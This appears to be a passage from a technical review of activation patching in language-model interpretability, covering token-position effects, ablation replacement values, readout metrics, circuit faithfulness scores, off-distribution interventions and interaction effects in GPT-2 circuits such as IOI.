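If an edge scores +3.0 at one position and −2.9 at another, the scores sum to 0.1, and the search discards an edge that matters at both. Summing can also overrate an edge. An edge that scores 0.3 at each of 15 positions totals 4.5 and ranks above one that scores 3.0 at one position and zero elsewhere, although the second edge has by far the largest single effect.

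Haklay and colleagues measured the first distortion on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once adding absolute values. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same method was used on different subsets of the data. The second distortion was about as large, at 17.5% compared with 3.6%.

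Their own method scores each edge separately at each position and also scores connections between positions, which run through attention. For these connections, it replaces one key, value or query, recomputes the head's output exactly, and uses the gradient from there on, much like the fix for saturated attention.

The test prompts described a war that began in, say, 1741, and the model had to complete the year it ended. Circuits that treat each token position separately reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary circuits did, and they used orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position even if the model needs it at only one. But the smaller circuit is also a more specific claim, since it implies that removing the edge at the other positions will do little harm.

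Token positions are easy to patch separately when all prompts follow one template. In ordinary text, phrases such as "the war" and "the Black Plague" differ in length, so the fifth token of one prompt may play the same role as the sixth token of another. For a single patch, the investigator can match tokens by role instead of position number, as Meng and colleagues did with the last token of the subject. But in GPT-2 a state also carries information about its position, so moving it from position 6 to position 5 changes more than the intended fact.

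To average over many such prompts, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and they add up the scores within each span. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema and apply it. It did better when it was also given the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer. Claude then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, whereas without this information it had put all four in one span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas.

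Schemas only work if the spans come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out much natural text. The original problem also remains on a smaller scale. The method adds up positive and negative scores within a span, so the scores of two tokens in a long name can still cancel out.

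## What should replace an activation, and how should the effect be measured?

After choosing a site, an investigator must decide what to replace the activation with and which output quantity to record. Both decisions affect which components look important.

### Six replacement values

As before, $M(x)$ is the value a site takes on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, a)$ is the readout on $x$ when the site holds the value $a$. An ordinary run gives $Y(x, M(x))$. The table lists what the common methods substitute for $M(x)$.

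| Method | Replacement value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What does the model lose without anything this component adds? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[M(x')]$, the average over a set of prompts | What does it lose without the information that varies across those prompts? |
| Gaussian noise | $M(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution | Does the behaviour survive random damage to this information? |
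| Resample ablation | $M(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from the task's prompts | What happens if this component responds to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual prompt | $M(\pi(x))$, where $\pi$ changes chosen words of $x$ | Does this component carry the difference between these two prompts? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[L(x, a)]$ | How well could the model do if this component knew nothing about the prompt? |

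In the last row, $L(x, a)$ measures how far fixing the site at $a$ moves the model's predictions on $x$ from its ordinary ones. Many papers also call the counterfactual method "resample ablation".

Suppose a head's output on "The Colosseum is in" is $(4, 1, 3)$. The first number is the same on every prompt, the second encodes the language (1 for English, −1 for Italian), and the third encodes the landmark (3 for the Colosseum, −2 for the Louvre). Patching from "The Louvre is in" gives $(4, 1, -2)$, which changes only the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, gives $(4, -1, 3)$, which changes only the language. Zero ablation gives $(0, 0, 0)$. If the model then fails, the investigator can't tell which of the three numbers the model needed. It may have failed because it lost the 4, which has nothing to do with landmarks or language.

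A counterfactual prompt tests only what differs between the two prompts, so the result on the IOI task depends on which names the investigator changes. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three Name Mover Heads when they changed the second "John", but they found all three with most combinations of method and readout when they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary".

Zero ablation and noise can easily produce an off-distribution state, and mean ablation can produce one too. If a site holds $(3, 0)$ on half the prompts and $(0, 3)$ on the other half, its mean is $(1.5, 1.5)$, a value it never takes.

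### Noise or a different prompt?

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement in 2023, when both were common. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, as in causal tracing. For token replacement, they swapped the key words for similar ones, which gives an ordinary prompt with a different answer. They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the IOI task and a task about years in GPT-2 small, completing Python documentation in a four-layer model, and arithmetic in GPT-J.

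For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts, on which GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49%. They restored five consecutive MLP blocks at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

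Restoring several blocks together also gave a sharper peak than adding up their individual effects. With noise, the peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of 3 blocks, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise trying single layers first.

On the IOI task, they changed the second occurrence of the subject's name in 500 prompts and patched all 144 heads one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows how many heads of each class they detected.

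| Corruption and readout | Name Mover | Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition | Negative Name Mover | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

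When the effect was measured by probability, noise also detected a less clear-cut Duplicate Token Head, which the table doesn't count. This head helps the model on clean prompts but appeared to hurt it in the noised runs. It is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but under noise the heads split their attention between the indirect object (0.26) and the subject (0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). This is reasonable evidence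 for one circuit in one small model, and Zhang and Nanda call it tentative.

On the task about years, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Noise and token replacement identified mostly different heads, and only those from token replacement matched earlier studies. On the Python task, noise again gave messier results, although both methods consistently found the two heads that matter most. On arithmetic, it was token replacement that gave the sharper peaks, up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction. Noise therefore doesn't exaggerate every effect, so scaling the results down can't correct for it.

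Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that noise also has a practical problem, because the model can still recover the right answer at a slightly lower noise level than the one used in causal tracing.

### Why probability can hide a component

If a component changes the correct token's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the logit difference to any competing token also changes by 2, but the change in the correct token's probability depends on its initial probability.

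| Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 11.9% | −38.1 points | −1.43 |
| 3% | −2 | 0.4% | −2.6 points | −1.97 |
| 0.05% | −2 | 0.007% | −0.04 points | −2.00 |
| 98% | +2 | 99.7% | +1.7 points | +0.02 |

The second and third rows show how measuring probability can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt, where the correct answer is already unlikely. If its probability is 3%, patching a component can't lower it by more than 3 percentage points.

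This happened to head 10 in layer 11, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads. After token replacement, the indirect object had an average probability of 0.03, so the largest possible negative effect was −0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold at −0.027. The head's effect was −0.022, so Zhang and Nanda missed it. With noise, the indirect object's probability was 0.13, so a larger negative effect was possible. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005. They then missed both negative heads when they measured probability, but still detected them with the logit difference.

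The last row shows saturation. Once the probability is near 100%, even a large increase in the logit barely changes it. Log probability has the same problem there, but it works well when the probability is near zero.

The choice of readout can also change which token positions look important. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of the MLP blocks at the subject's last token with their total effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio of last to middle was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by the logit difference. Causal tracing's emphasis on the last subject token therefore depends partly on its use of probability.

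| Readout | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Ignores components that raise both answers equally | Can improve when a patch only damages the wrong answer |
| Log probability | Shows changes when the answer is unlikely | Saturates near 100%; also changes when other tokens' logits change |
| Probability | Easy to interpret | Hides changes near 0% and 100% |
| KL divergence from the clean output | Covers all tokens and detects harmful as well as helpful components | Includes changes unrelated to the task |
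| Accuracy or rank | Measures whether the model gets the answer right | Misses effects that don't cross the threshold |

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. An outsider can also compute it when an API returns log probabilities. But it can show partial recovery when a patch has broken the model, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that makes all tokens equally likely gives a difference of 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Investigators can catch this by looking at the two logits separately, and calculating several readouts takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

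### How much can the method change a circuit's score?

The same choices affect a whole circuit's score. Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in such a test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the behaviour, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

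Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit at each token position. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the score rose substantially. They got lower scores when they replaced activations with values from individual prompts instead of means. Scores were also lower when they ablated a component at every position, including those where it belongs to the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

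The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave considerably higher scores. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore look good even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

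*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, an online summary of this work, describes the IOI circuit and a circuit for Python documentation as "much less faithful than reported". The IOI circuit was unfaithful because it favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Its median score was well above 100% when connections were ablated at specific positions, the test that best matches the circuit's description.

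Newer studies show the same sensitivity. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits that had been tested with counterfactual prompts scored 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits worked slightly better on the kind of input they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. A simple precaution is to repeat the main experiments with a second method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did by adding mean ablation to its zero-ablation tests.

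Some disagreements arise because researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore scores the two goals separately. One score is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the other is higher for circuits that match the full model. Leaving the Negative Name Mover Heads out of a circuit could improve the first score and worsen the second.

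### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can damage performance by deleting information the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the component's information matters. If a head's replacement value encodes "Alice" when the prompt mentions only Mary and John, the model may fail because of "Alice" and not because it has lost "Mary".

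Their solution is to find the constant value $a^*$ that gives the lowest average loss, starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. No method whose replacement value is independent of the prompt can achieve a lower average loss. To prove this, let $g(a)$ be the average loss over all prompts when the site is fixed at $a$. Any such method draws its value $A$ from some distribution, so its average loss is $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$, which can't be smaller than the minimum of $g$, $g(a^*)$. This result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual prompts, because their replacement values depend on the original prompt.

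The difference is large in practice. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. They argue that most of the damage from these three methods is spoofing. Optimal ablation was much closer to counterfactual prompts, with 88.9% of their loss and a similar ranking of components (correlation 0.907). The correlation between zero ablation and counterfactual prompts was only 0.590.

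Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 connections. The circuits' loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The choice of method also affected how Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit compared with those found by automated search. Under the other methods, the searches found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

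They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, using a trained constant instead of noise to remove the subject. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with up to 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so the effect is concentrated in fewer layers when the constant is used.

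A weakness of optimal ablation is that its constant can carry information about the task, even though it carries none about the individual prompt. On IOI prompts, it could encode that the next word is a name, since that is always true. A circuit tested this way may therefore get task information from the ablated components, and this could add up because each one has its own trained constant. The low losses show that small circuits can do the prompt-specific part of the task, but they are weaker evidence that such circuits can do the whole task. Mueller and colleagues include optimal ablation among the baselines in their benchmark, but they use counterfactual prompts for all of the benchmark's evaluations.

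### Do interventions produce states the model never has?

One argument for counterfactual prompts is that patching from them inserts only values the component really takes. However, the patched run mixes states from two prompts, so its combination of activations usually does not occur in an unpatched run.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching only part of a vector can make even a single vector unnatural. Suppose a site's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is 1.41 times as far from the centre as the farthest natural state. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes guarantee that combining coordinates from two natural states gives another natural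 state.

They then measured the divergence in Llama models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes of states, rebuilding a state with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes states with a small number of features), and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to exchange between two runs. All three produced states that were further from natural states than natural states are from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not that it makes the results wrong.

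Divergence is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network ignores it. If the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the output is the same. Divergence is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units:

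$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network outputs class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The natural states of class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. The natural states of class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, which activate none of the units, so no natural state activates $u_3$.

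Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class-B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network now outputs class A, as expected. But $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both zero, and the output comes entirely from $u_3$, through a mechanism the network never otherwise uses.

The same network shows why averages are risky. The mean of the two class-A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, activates none of the units, so the network assigns it to class B.

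An unnatural state may also change behaviour only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives class A as expected until another input exceeds 0.75, when the output switches to a third class. With natural states, that input can't cause the switch while it is below 1. An investigator who tests only one context could miss the difference.

### Can one remove or detect the harmful cases?

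Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to interventions that researchers train, such as DAS. During training, they add a penalty for moving away from natural states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - \bar h \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, \bar h)\right]$$

Here $\hat h$ is the patched state, and $\bar h$ is the average of natural states with the properties the patched state should have. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a small artificial network, training on a modified version of the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The modified penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

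The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a state close to the natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also can't be applied to an ordinary patch, which has no parameters to train.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states can identify harmful interventions. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions depended on them. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a success through a hidden pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because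 interventions that worked through a hidden pathway were often closer to the natural states than genuine ones.

Liu and Chen use a better test. They force every neuron after the patched site to stay within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the logit difference disappears. The test scored 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, so nobody yet has a reliable test for that case.

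These results weaken a common defence of patching experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched Gemma 3 at one token position and recovered 24.3% of its stated confidence. The same patch at the next position recovered −1.4%, although both patches moved the state equally far from its original value. This is good evidence against general disruption, which should have affected both positions. The paper concludes that its results are not off-distribution artefacts, but equal distances don't rule out a hidden pathway at only one position.

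Hidden pathways may still be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen trained DAS to intervene without using the directions that normally carry the information. The test can't detect unusual combinations of normal values, so the true rates may be higher. The risk seems greatest when an algorithm searches for any change that gives the desired answer. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that gives good outputs, so it should get the same test, which Liu and Chen did not run.

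### Can an unusual state still answer a question?

Some questions about a network can only be answered by putting it in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Suppose two sites hold numbers $a$ and $b$ that are equal on every ordinary prompt. The readout could be $2a$, $a + b$ or $2b$, and ordinary runs can't distinguish these hypotheses because all three give the same output. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ distinguishes them, since the network still computes a definite output from that state, which is 2, 1 or 0 respectively.

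Kadu and colleagues make the general point that two hypotheses are distinguishable only if they disagree on some state that the experiment reaches. An investigator who insists on natural states therefore cannot distinguish some hypotheses. Grant and colleagues accept that the harm from unnatural states depends on the claim. To show that a network ignores some direction, for example, one has to move the state along that direction, whether or not the result is natural. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the exact quantity their method targets, which would prevent many of these disputes.

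This reply works for claims about how the network responds to an intervention, but not for the further claim that the network uses the same mechanism on ordinary prompts. In Grant and colleagues' example, adding the average difference changes the answer to class A, but the network doesn't normally recognise class A that way, and the changed answer is no evidence that it does.

### When is ablation the better test?

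Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a corrupted prompt over ablation in most situations. Their main reason is that the investigator can choose which information to change and keep the rest. They also think such patches tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

But sometimes the shared information is what the investigator wants to test. Miller and colleagues use a small transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same in every prompt of the same length. Patching this connection from another prompt of that length changes nothing, so by that test the circuit doesn't need it. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the model fails. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this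 model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit defined by patching.

In the IOI task, patching between a prompt whose answer is "John" and one whose answer is "Mary" can't find the components that make the model output a name at all, because both answers are names. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for finding those components and mean ablation for finding the ones that choose between the names.

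Mean ablation is also useful when a patch would push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In a test where Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options, mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Patching the whole model from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the patch supplied the wrong sport. Mean ablation is therefore the better baseline for measuring how well the model does without the information.

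Some behaviours have no natural counterfactual prompt. Li and Janson point out that most studies with matched prompts use simple tasks built from templates, and that choosing the pairs takes judgement. For broader behaviours, mean or optimal ablation may be the only practical choice.

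## Does patching one component measure that component's own contribution?

Even with a well-chosen replacement value and readout, the measured effect of a patch depends on what the other components are doing. For example, suppose two components, A and B, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In an OR model, the readout is 1 if at least one of them outputs 1. In an AND model, it is 1 only if both do.

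| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A noised (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A denoised (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Interaction effect (noising minus denoising) | −1 | 1 |

Noising A in the OR model gives a score of 0, as it would for a component the model never uses, although A alone could produce the behaviour. Denoising A in the AND model also gives 0, although the behaviour fails without A. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases to show that neither noising nor denoising alone can determine both whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

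Running both noising and denoising is better than running only one, but a component can have no effect in either test and still matter. Suppose three components each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the readout follows the majority. Noising one component leaves a majority of ones, and denoising one leaves a majority of zeros. Each component therefore has a noising effect, a denoising effect and an interaction effect of 0, although the three together fully determine the answer. The investigator has to change two of them in the same run to discover this.

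### Why every component has a bypass

In a transformer, information can always get past a patched component. The residual stream running past an attention head contains everything earlier layers wrote, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs to it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass. Noising changes the component while the bypass carries information from the clean prompt, and denoising changes it while the bypass carries information from the corrupted one. Later layers take the sum of the component's output and the bypass as input, and because these layers are nonlinear, the effect of changing the component depends on what the bypass adds.

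They calculate the interaction effect of a component $M$ from four runs:

$$\text{INT} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, M(\text{clean})) - Y(\text{clean}, M(\text{corrupted})) + Y(\text{corrupted})$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, this is the interaction effect of −1.5 calculated earlier. Rearranging the terms gives

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). The identity holds by definition, so it isn't a discovery about transformers. Researchers still have to measure how large the interaction is and whether it changes any conclusions.

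Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the pure indirect effect (PIE) as the effect that flows through the component alone, because denoising keeps the paths that bypass the component at their corrupted values. But those values are only one possible state of the rest of the model. If an investigator swaps which prompt counts as clean, the noising and denoising effects trade places, apart from their signs. Neither effect therefore measures what the component contributes regardless of context.

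### When is the interaction large?

Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the same difference for its bypass, and $\Psi$ the readout as a function of the residual stream that the component writes to. If $\Psi$ is twice continuously differentiable, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

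The matrix $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the readout, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The maximum is over the same parallelogram. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the interaction can be large only if the component and its bypass both change a lot and the later layers respond nonlinearly.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number, the sum of the component and the bypass, and the readout is its square. Going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component from 0 to 1 and the bypass from 0 to 3. The readout is then 16 for the clean run, 1 with only the component clean, 9 with only the bypass clean, and 0 for the corrupted run, so the interaction is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. The formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative of a square is 2, and 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

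Curvature also explains the signs in the table. When each component outputs 0 or 1, OR equals min(A + B, 1), which rises and then goes flat, so a second active component adds nothing. AND equals max(A + B − 1, 0), which stays flat until both are active. Strictly, the formula doesn't cover functions with corners like these, but saturation still makes the interaction negative, and a threshold still makes it positive.

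The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and its bypass simply add up. This is common in transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights. Such models are popular for testing circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of them, and in 99 the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so an interaction arises only when an operation combines two things that both changed, for example by comparing two counts. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained ones.

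### Do noising and denoising find the same heads?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
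| IOI | Swap the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Completing a later year | Set the starting year's last two digits to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Replace all names with three unrelated ones | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Replace all names with three unrelated ones | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | Set the starting year's last two digits to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement is high when the two prompts are nearly the same, as expected from the bound. The lowest values probably make the problem look worse than it is, because a rank correlation counts every head equally and most heads barely affect a given task. Some of the disagreement must therefore be about the order of heads that nobody would include in a circuit.

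However, it also affects heads central to the IOI circuit. The next table gives average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small over 1,000 prompt pairs, where each corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Rows add up, apart from rounding.

| Head | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover, layer 9 head 9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Name Mover, layer 9 head 6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
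| Induction, layer 5 head 5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| S-Inhibition, layer 8 head 6 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Negative Name Mover, layer 10 head 7 | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

When the model's 144 heads are ranked by noising effect instead of denoising effect, the top Name Mover Head drops from 1st to 12th place. Head 6 in layer 9 drops from 2nd to 142nd, as if it were one of the most harmful heads in the model.

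Ranking by denoising effect instead recovers these heads but misses others. The circuit's nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads help detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26 (the number of heads in the circuit), but denoising ranks only one of them there. This is probably because neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring a Duplicate Token Head restores information about which earlier name to avoid, but the Name Mover Heads still have no "Mary" to copy.

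Two rankings can agree because both miss the same mechanism, so choosing prompts on which they agree doesn't solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the correlation between them rises to 0.919, but noising then ranks all four Induction Heads outside the top 26.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the interaction as a diagnostic rather than trying to eliminate it. Measuring it takes only the two single-site patches and two ordinary runs. Averages over prompt pairs can hide large variation, though. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs exceeded the size of its mean.

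### Patching several components together

A component's interaction effect describes its relationship with everything else at once. To find out which components interact, one needs joint patching. If $E(\mathcal{C})$ is the effect of noising all components in a set $\mathcal{C}$ in the same run, the multi-component theorem of Vaidvanathan and colleagues gives

$$E(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} E(M) + \sum_{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C},\, |\mathcal{T}| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(\mathcal{T})$$

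The cross-interaction xINT of a pair of components is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. For a larger group, the cross-interactions of all smaller groups within it are subtracted as well. In the OR model, noising both components has an effect of 1 and noising either one alone has an effect of 0, so the cross-interaction is 1. In the AND model, all three effects are 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These signs are the opposite of those in the first table because xINT measures something different. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone.

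In the majority example, every pair has a cross-interaction of 1 and the group of three has −2, and these add up to the joint effect of 1. The number of terms soon becomes unmanageable as components are added. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million groups of two or more.

Researchers can still compare a few large groups. Noising all 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. So the heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised, and no single number describes their contribution.

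The cross-interaction is negative in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with an Induction, Duplicate Token or Previous Token Head. This fits the published account, in which the S-Inhibition Heads pass on information from the other three types, so disrupting one head in a pair makes the other matter less.

Joint patching can also correct an account based on single patches. Earlier work described the first MLP blocks of GPT-2 small mostly as a chain when the model completes a later year. Ablating the layer 1 block lowered the readout by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.517 (counting layers from 0). Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. If the blocks formed a chain, ablating both would have lowered it by less than the sum, so these two blocks partly duplicate each other's work.

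Wang and colleagues had used the same idea to check whether their IOI circuit was complete. They removed a set of heads from the circuit, removed the same set from the full model, and compared the logit differences that remained. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should match for every set. They roughly matched for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that can still perform much of the task when certain heads are missing.

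### Compensation after ablation

The best-known interaction in the IOI circuit is between the Name Mover Heads and their backups. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads and found that performance barely dropped. They then looked again for heads that act directly on the output, and labelled eight of them Backup Name Mover Heads, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Part of the compensation came from the Negative Name Mover Heads, which became less harmful, with one beginning to help.

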